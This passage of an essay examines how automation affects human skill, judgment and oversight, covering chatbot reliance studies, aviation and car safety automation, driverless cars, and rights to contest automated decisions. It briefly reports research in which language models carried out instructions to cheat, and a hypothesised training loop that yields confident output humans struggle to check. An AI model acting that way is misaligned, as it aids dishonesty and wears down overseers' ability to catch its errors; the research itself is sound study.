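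Learning with a machine can also help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had first learnt colonoscopy with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. Those who had learnt with AI did better in later examinations, but the study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. A benefit from AI is still plausible, because a trainee sees her mistake at once when the system marks a growth she has overlooked, whereas a programmer who receives finished code never finds out which mistakes she would have made.

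Carr makes the same point about spelling, according to The New Atlantis. A writer learns a little from a spell-checker that only marks possible misspellings, but nothing from autocorrect.

### People who stop judging

A person can keep a skill and still stop using it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without it when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed about four in five of its wrong answers. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done. People did better,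 but the chatbot's wrong answers still misled many.

Trusting a chatbot on a puzzle is not very foolish if chatbots usually get such puzzles right. Shaw and Nave measured how much people relied on a chatbot during a single session, but showing that people are becoming passive requires evidence of change over time.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a user's beliefs, values or actions might be departing from reality or from what the user really wanted. For instance, some people asked Claude to write a message to a partner and seem to have sent it word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which is still a lot of people given how many use Claude. They were more common when people asked about relationships or how to live. Users also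 tended to rate conversations with these signs more favourably than others, so a company that relied on ratings would not spot the problem. However, a transcript can't show how long someone thought before asking, and some of these users may have been indecisive long before they had a chatbot.

Delegating a decision can also make it easier to do something wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die roll they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the number themselves, and others instructed a machine to report it.

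| How people reported | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the number themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set the machine's goal, from accuracy to profit | About 12–16% |

To cheat, participants who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die showed a three. Those who set a goal only had to move a dial towards profit. They still made a choice, so "passive" doesn't quite describe them. But the interface let them choose without stating what they had chosen, and this seems to have mattered more than delegation itself.

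In further experiments, people gave written instructions to either a language model or another person. When told to cheat fully, the models usually complied, while the people often refused, even though obeying would have earned them more. The stakes were small, and a clerk who could lose her job might be more obedient. Still, an organisation that replaces its staff with software may lose people who would have refused a dishonest order.

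### Whether overseeing AI wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies these worries to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments. Its main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that argues from other people's findings and reports no new experiment.

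The user of an agent wants her task done, but she also has to approve the agent's steps and foresee what could go wrong. The agent produces plans and actions faster than she can read them and keeps asking for permission, so she starts to approve requests without much thought. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent now does the work, the user also gets less practice at the task and becomes less able to spot a bad step.

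Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions and judge them partly by how often users approve. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may produce more output of that kind, which is harder to check properly. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

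One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The reply is that explanations help, but reading them takes attention that overseers are already short of, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A third objection is that well-designed AI will eventually need no oversight. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

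The argument that automation makes people passive is well supported for attention, since decades of experiments have found that people monitor reliable machines badly. The evidence that people permanently lose abilities is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. But a brain may well do less while a machine does the writing, and this doesn't show that the person can no longer write without help.

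The slogan may also be wrong about the cause, since people may lose skill because they no longer do the task, not because they oversee it. A programmer who writes her own code in the morning and reviews an agent's code in the afternoon oversees work but still gets practice. If Casner and colleagues are right that pilots keep their mental skills by following the flight closely, then attentive oversight preserves some ability, and people lose it when they oversee inattentively.

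### When a lost skill is no loss

People have long complained that tools weaken the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus of Egypt tells the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of their own memory. He was probably right that people with books memorise less than people without them, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that memory back.

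Schools had a similar worry about calculators. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did as well as other students at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, or better. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where long use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. A later meta-analysis of 54 studies (Ellington, 2003) was also broadly reassuring.

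These findings are good evidence that a machine doesn't have to destroy the skill it replaces. But the students were still learning arithmetic from a teacher, which makes them more like the Turkish students with the tutor version than those who could get answers on demand. The studies don't show what would happen to children who had only ever used a calculator.

A bolder reply is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. The reviewers in The New Atlantis noticed that they had become worse at spelling by hand since they began to use autocorrect, and they admit that people disagree about whether this matters. Someone who nearly always writes with autocorrect loses very little by spelling worse without it.

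This reply fails when the person is still the fallback. An airline can't claim that its pilots no longer need to fly by hand if its procedures give them the aircraft when the speed sensors freeze. Nor can a bank let its officers forget how to judge a loan if it expects them to catch the software's mistakes. Let *f* be the chance in a year that a person has to take over, *L* the extra loss to expect if she is out of practice, and *k* the yearly cost of keeping her in practice. The practice is worth paying for when

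*f* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a pilot faces a serious failure once in 20 years, and being out of practice raises the chance of a crash by 1 percentage point. If a crash costs the equivalent of a billion dollars, the expected loss is 500,000 dollars a year, far more than a few days in a simulator would cost. If a writer's autocorrect stops working, the loss *L* is a few misspelt words.

An organisation that doesn't want to pay for practice can stop relying on the person. Lifts used to have attendants who lined the car up with each floor by hand. Passengers don't need that skill now, because a faulty lift is designed to stop and they can wait for an engineer. The engineer still needs practice, which she gets by repairing lifts.

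### Measuring skill over years

Researchers could test whether experienced people lose skill by randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI in every examination, in none, or on all but one day a week. Each doctor would search recorded examinations without help before the trial and every six months for about five years. A panel of experts would need to agree on the answers beforehand, so that a change in the patients could not affect the scores.

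The researchers should also check real examinations, since people may concentrate harder in a test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28 to 22 per cent, they would need about 810 unaided examinations in each group, and more in practice because one doctor's results tend to resemble each other. At the end, doctors whose scores had fallen would work without AI for a few weeks and take the test again. If their scores recovered quickly, a hospital could fix the problem by scheduling some unaided days. If they didn't, the hospital would have good reason to stop treating those doctors as a fallback.

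Trainees would need a separate trial that follows them until they work independently. Such trials will become harder to run as AI spreads, because patients may object to being examined without it and there will be fewer doctors who have never used it.

Unwillingness to judge is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of it. Researchers could give a random half of a large group an assistant that handles their everyday decisions for a year, then present everyone with decisions that the assistant can't make, such as how to vote on a local plan or whether to move an elderly parent. They could record whether people look for information, whether they form their own view, and what they did with any time the assistant saved them. The results would give some support to Whitehead's hope if people with the assistant put more thought into these decisions than the others did, and to Danaher's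 fear if they asked somebody else to decide.

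## Who has the last word when operator and machine disagree

A pilot who has kept her skills can use them only if the aircraft lets her. Designers therefore have to decide what happens when a person and a machine disagree and there is no time to work out which is right. A person who can always override the machine can do so even when she is wrong, but if she can't override it, nobody can correct the machine when its sensors fail. Makers of aircraft and cars have made opposite choices, and investigators have counted many of the results.

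### Hard and soft limits

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. If the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. If the pilot pulls out of a dive too sharply, the load can damage the structure.

On a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers read the pilot's control movements and send electrical signals to the wings and tail, so engineers can program the computers to stop short of a dangerous limit. Airbus extended this protection to all the critical limits with the A320 in 1988 (Airbus, 2023). In normal operation, the computers cap the angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

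Unlike Airbus, Boeing lets the pilot of its 777 push past the limits, though the controls get heavier and warnings come on as she nears one. Engineers call Boeing's limits soft and Airbus's hard. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority".

Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, presented the dispute through two men who knew both designs. One of them, Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for the American pilots' union, objected that Airbus limited pilots to 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity), although engineers build in a 50 per cent margin, so the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain would willingly risk damaging the aircraft to avoid it. Rogers wanted a button that would allow another 0.5 g with each press.

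His side's strongest example was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost thrust in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover. The dive tore off parts of the tail, but the crew landed the plane in San Francisco.

John Lauber of Airbus replied that his company's computers would have sacrificed height to maintain speed, so the dive would never have started. He also thought that an extra half a g could turn a near-stall into a stall, and that nobody had the data to train pilots to use such a button. Lauber's argument is strong for the errors his engineers had foreseen. But he conceded that there were probably circumstances they had not foreseen, and Rogers was worried about those.

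A hard limit also depends on accurate measurements. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions during a climb from Bilbao. The computers used the two readings that agreed, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down, even though the co-pilot pulled back on the stick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it. They later turned off one of the computers that supplied the data, which removed the protection. Airbus designs some protections to switch off after certain multiple failures, as happened on Air France 447, but this one stayed on because the failed sensors agreed with each other.

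### What accident records can show

Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports 91 per cent fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight in aircraft with envelope protection than in the previous generation, over more than 293 million flights. Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787, whose limits pilots can override, among the protected aircraft, so the figure supports having limits but can't show whether pilots should have that power. The newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways, which may explain part of the fall.

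Boeing's accident tables allow a closer comparison of aircraft types. A *hull loss* is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it too costly to repair. The figures for the first two types below come from Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and those for the other two come from the previous edition, the *2024 Statistical Summary*.

| Aircraft | Limits on the pilot | Hull losses | Per million departures |
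|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 family (before the neo) | Hard | 32 | 0.17 |
| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | Conventional controls | 23 | 0.16 |
| Airbus A330 (before the neo) | Hard | 6 | 0.38 |
| Boeing 777 | Soft | 4 | 0.24 |

The A330 and the 777 are the fairest pair for comparing hard limits with soft ones, but ten losses between them are far too few to show which is safer. Even if the two types flew equally often and were equally safe, ten losses would split unevenly about three times in four.

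Most hull losses also have nothing to do with the limits. The A320 family's count, for example, includes an Air Busan aircraft that burned while parked in January 2025. When a limit prevents a stall, the aircraft lands normally and the event doesn't appear in any accident table. To compare the designs properly, researchers would need flight recordings of every time a pilot pushed against a limit, and an estimate of what would have happened under the other design. Without such evidence, the American programme described in SKYbrary's *SE040* asked manufacturers to build in protection "using hard or soft limits".

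### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force has given a machine a much narrower power, with clearer results. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of deaths in the F-16 fighter to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. Some lose track of the ground, and others pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain.

The system continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when the path comes too close to the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

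A rough calculation shows why it can wait so long. If a jet flies at speed *v* in a dive at angle *θ* and pulls up with a net acceleration *a*, it loses a height of about

(*v*² / *a*) × (1 − cos *θ*).

An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second loses about 210 metres of height while pulling up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. A pilot who takes two seconds to notice and react loses another 250 metres first. The system can therefore leave the decision to the pilot until well after a person would have had to start reacting. By then, a pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will nearly always have acted, so the system seldom interrupts a deliberate manoeuvre.

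The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 and 12. Both totals come from the organisations that developed the system, and neither includes a count of needless activations. But an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive, so most of the saves are hard to dispute.

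The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. The override doesn't help a pilot who has passed out, but it protects an alert pilot from a false activation.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing had long held that pilots should have the final say, but two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed while their pilots struggled to counteract the software. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

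*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how MCAS became dangerous. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

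Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker, the KC-46.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements per activation | One | Could repeat |
| How the pilot stopped it | Pulled back on the stick | Diagnosed a runaway stabiliser and used two cutout switches |

Pilots did not know any of this. On the day Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official who had not heard about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing employees had earlier planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more training and closer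 scrutiny.

Boeing's test pilot typically took about four seconds to react to a false activation, and Boeing also found that a delay of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. It did not give the FAA this result. For its safety assessment, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

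On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to turn off electrical power to the stabiliser using the cutout switches. The plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of the switches.

Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise the nose and dealt with a stream of other alerts. They never used the switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators also blamed the maintenance and the crew's handling of checklists, according to an extract in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

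After that crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off, and the crew used the switches, according to Ethiopia's investigators. With the stabiliser's electrical power cut, they had to move it by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew restored the electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

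Both crews could override the system, but the first did not know what it had to override, and the second could not regain control after doing so. The crashes therefore give little support to either side of the argument about limits, because a machine with a bad sensor kept acting against pilots who were right, and being able to switch it off did not save them. Boeing's later changes included comparing both sensors, letting MCAS act only once per event, and keeping its force low enough for a pilot to counter with the control column.

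### Brakes, belts and speed limits

Car makers have tried similar ideas on millions of ordinary drivers. *Automatic emergency braking* monitors the road ahead, warns the driver and brakes if she doesn't respond in time. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, Cicchino (2017) compared similar cars with and without these systems. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50 per cent less often. Letting the machine act therefore prevented many crashes that a warning alone did not.

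Newer systems seem to work slightly better. In 2025, PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US government, reported a 46 per cent reduction for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. The benefit for pedestrians is smaller. Cicchino (2022) found 27 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians overall, but no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. The systems also sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, widened an investigation of about three million Hondas after complaints about such braking. Drivers can usually override the system by steering or pressing the accelerator.

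The seat-belt interlock had a much worse reception. American rules required most cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that prevented them from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, observed that 59 per cent of drivers wore belts in cars with the interlock, against 28 per cent in 1973 cars with a buzzer and a light. But a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and many drivers disabled the device or fastened the belt behind them. Owners complained to Congress, which in October 1974 banned the government from requiring interlocks or any buzzer lasting more than eight seconds.

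Safety engineers rank engineering controls such as the seat-belt interlock above warnings, but the interlock worked only if users left it alone. It interrupted every trip to prevent an injury that most drivers never suffer. Belt use in the United States later rose to about 91 per cent through laws, police enforcement and reminders that drivers can ignore, but this took decades, and many people died in the meantime.

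The European Union took a gentler approach to speeding. Since July 2024, it has required every new car sold there to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which reads signs or a map and then sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back on the pedal or slows the car. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator, or switch it off until the next time the car is started.

Because drivers can override the limit, it is only a default, and it probably saves fewer lives than a fixed limit would. Before the law, Carsten and Tate (2005) predicted in *Intelligent speed adaptation* that a system drivers could switch off would prevent about half as many injury accidents as one they couldn't. But their forecast assumed that the car would always have the right limit. A car on a motorway that detected a 30 sign on a side road would be dangerous if the driver couldn't override it. An unpopular fixed limit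 might also have been repealed, as the interlock was, and then it would have saved no lives.

### When the machine can safely insist

Systems that override the operator or act without the operator's input have done best when they had a narrow trigger and a person had almost no time to respond. The F-16 system makes one decision, when waiting for the pilot would often kill him. The seat-belt interlock also had a simple trigger, but the driver had plenty of time to buckle up, so overruling her needed a stronger justification.

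False alarms matter in two different ways. Let *r* be how often the machine intervenes correctly, *B* the average harm this prevents, *f* how often it intervenes wrongly and *H* the average harm that causes. Letting it act does more good than harm when

*r* × *B* > *f* × *H*.

Suppose that over a certain distance a fleet of cars brakes correctly 5 times, saving 10,000 each time, and brakes unnecessarily 20 times, at an average cost of 200. Correct braking saves 50,000 and unnecessary braking costs 4,000, so the system is well worth having. Yet four in five of the interventions drivers experience are mistakes, so drivers may switch the system off. On an aircraft near the ground, *H*, the harm from a false activation, can be the death of everyone on board, so false activations can outweigh the benefit even if they are very rare.

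This is why independent sensors matter. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on only one flight in ten billion. This calculation can be misleading, as the Lufthansa sensors show, because the same cold, wet air can freeze two sensors at once. A second sensor of a different kind therefore protects better than a copy of the first.

Returning control to the pilot quickly limits the damage from a wrong automatic intervention. A single wrong pull-up frightens an F-16 pilot, whereas MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down again and again until the aircraft crashed.

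### Supervised cars and driverless cars

A driverless car fails some of these tests by design, because it makes every driving decision and has nobody on board to return control to. The case for using it therefore has to rest on its overall record.

The alternative, automation that a driver supervises and can override, also has a poor record. In 2024 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, finished reviewing crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was probably in use. It identified 211 in which the car ran into something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. The agency selected these crashes, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found no convincing evidence in 2024 that such systems prevent crashes, beyond the benefit of features like emergency braking.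 The driver can overrule the system but may not be paying attention when she needs to, as we would expect from decades of experiments on monitoring.

The best data on driverless cars come from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for Waymo, published the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85 per cent rarer, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent.

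The comparison group was human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, based on police reports. The researchers had to estimate how many injuries go unreported to the police, which affects the result. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault, which works against the company. But the human group included drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking, so the study doesn't show that Waymo's software is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re got closer to that comparison in 2024, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had about 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent car models.

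Waymo's record is also partly due to people. When the software is uncertain, the car can send a question to remote staff, who answer it or suggest a path while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. This is too slow for a split-second emergency, but it can help with a confusing road closure if enough staff are free. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked the road.

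Software can also follow a sensible rule in the wrong situation. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually right after a collision, but a person at the wheel would probably have known that somebody was under the car.

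On this evidence, Waymo is justified in leaving out the driver on the kinds of street it has been tested on. There is less evidence on deaths because they are rare. If human drivers kill at a rate of *λ* per mile, an equally dangerous fleet would have a chance of *e*^(−*λm*) of driving *m* miles without a death. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3/*λ*. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to reach that threshold. With one death, it would need about 435 million.

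Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, so a growing fleet could supply this evidence fairly soon. Investigators would still have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another vehicle.

The verdict on driverless cars should be less favourable if serious crashes are as common as with human drivers once the cars move onto motorways or into snow, or if one software fault causes the same fatal mistake across a fleet. The same applies if independent researchers with access to the raw data find many unreported injuries, or if the low crash rate depends on more remote help than companies could provide to a larger fleet. Testing this last possibility would require companies to publish how often each car signals for help,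 how long staff take to answer, and what the car does while it waits. The case for driverless cars would be stronger if their death rate over several hundred million miles were low compared with that of sober drivers in new cars on the same roads.

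## What the people affected are owed

A low death rate is a good reason to allow driverless cars on the road, but the family of someone they kill can still ask who will answer for the death. People can have a similar complaint when software turns them down for a loan or a benefit, even if the decision is correct.

Suppose a bank's software refuses an applicant a loan that a careful loan officer with the same file would also have refused. The software didn't change the outcome, so anyone who thinks the bank still wronged her needs to explain what else it owed her.

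### Dignity, a hearing and a way to object

One answer is that the bank should have treated her as a person. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. They think showing that humans decide badly isn't enough to conclude that machines would do better.

People accept many decisions that no human makes, such as a speed camera's. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) suggests that full automation may be best for minor, routine enforcement. It adds that people may even prefer automation for some very serious choices, such as those settled by lottery, because then nobody has to judge who deserves what.

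Dignity seems to require a human decision mainly when the decision condemns somebody's conduct. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that equality requires the judge and the judged to be able to change places. A judge who jails a thief lives under the same law and could one day stand trial herself, but a machine could not. This is a decent argument for human judges in criminal courts. It is a weaker argument for human decisions on loans, because the bank is only forecasting whether the applicant will repay.

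She might also object that the software judged her by what other people did. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines this complaint with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, in another room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. If the screen had been red, only the friend would have noticed. A court has reason to want the friend's kind of evidence before it punishes someone, because people have less reason to obey the law if a court would convict them on statistics whatever they did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, not to establish what somebody did.

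Being heard is a separate interest, because many people want to explain themselves even when it won't change the result. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who think an official has treated them fairly are more willing to comply afterwards, though Huq notes that others have recently challenged this evidence. It also matters whether the hearing is real, and it isn't if an officer listens politely but has no power to change the refusal he then reads out.

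The applicant has a more practical interest in being able to contest the decision. Huq retells a story from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside general rules for how organisations build and run these systems.

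To contest a refusal by a bank's software, an applicant has to know what the software relied on, be able to offer evidence, and reach someone who can change the result. The bank owes this to everyone it refuses, even when the refusal is correct, because nobody knows beforehand which refusals are correct. The best explanation of how a bank can wrong someone with a correct decision is that it gave them no way to contest it.

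### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. On participation, he notes that American criminal law mostly protects a defendant's choice of a lawyer to speak for him, which isn't the same as taking part personally. Some people want a human reviewer because they hope for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

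Huq also suggests, but doesn't claim to prove, that software may sometimes protect people's dignity better than an official would. In a busy welfare office, an official may rank a claimant in minutes, discuss her failings in front of her, and dislike her. Software would spare her that. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. But someone who would rather fill in a benefit claim on a screen might still want to talk to a person if the agency refuses it.

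His most serious objection is that human review can be "undue process", a safeguard that makes decisions worse overall. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. But those judges gained discretion over every sentence, a much broader power than hearing appeals from people who think a machine has made a mistake.

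An invented example shows why the difference matters. A bank's software refuses 200 applicants, 40 of whom would have repaid. A reviewing officer reverses 60 per cent of the wrong refusals he sees and 15 per cent of the correct ones.

| Who gets a review | Wrong refusals he corrects | Right refusals he spoils | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 applicants | 24 of 40 | 24 of 160 | None |
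| Only those who ask (30 good applicants and 40 others) | 18 of 30 | 6 of 40 | 12 fewer |

With the same skill, the officer does better in the second row because people who know of a mistake in their file have more reason to ask for a review. But 10 good applicants never ask, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the software should not rely on flawed data and should meet the industry's usual performance standards. He admits that people still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality would require of it. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on his article, concludes that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

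Even perfectly calibrated software leaves some people with a grievance. If it gives 100 loan applicants a 12 per cent risk of default, 12 of them would default and 88 would repay. A bank that refuses anyone with a risk above 10 per cent would turn down all 100. The 88 would have received the well-calibrated decision that Huq says they are entitled to, but they would still benefit from a chance to show what the software missed.

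Huq himself thinks machine decisions are unsuitable where there is too little past data, where nobody can measure the outcome that matters, or where the question is partly ethical, as many questions in court are. His argument therefore applies much more to bail and welfare than to trials.

### What the law requires

The best-known right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. People have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

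Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might claim to fall outside it by having an officer sign every refusal. To prevent this, EU guidance from 2018, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, says that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Companies could also get round the rule by having one company calculate a score and another act on it, as in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a person known as OQ, and the lender refused OQ a loan. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting Article 22 for the first time,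 held that the score itself could be a decision.

Producing a credit score counts as an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the wording quoted by Michalsons, a law firm. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency and not just the lender. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied. It didn't specify how much a lender has to rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it.

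In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in terms that person can understand. Providing only a formula is not enough. This makes the right to contest more useful, because applicants need to know the reasons for a decision to dispute them.

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, must design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override them and stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*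 (July 2026).

The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill. The change would let a company automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree before the bill becomes law.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves the law from restricting most automated decisions towards letting people challenge them. Organisations may automate more freely if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The Act keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

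In 2026, California banned employers from using AI alone to fire people. The case for involving a human is fairly strong, because a dismissal often involves judging what a worker did and can take away the income she lives on. But a manager could satisfy the wording of such a ban by signing whatever the software recommends, which would give the worker no real protection.

### When nobody seems responsible

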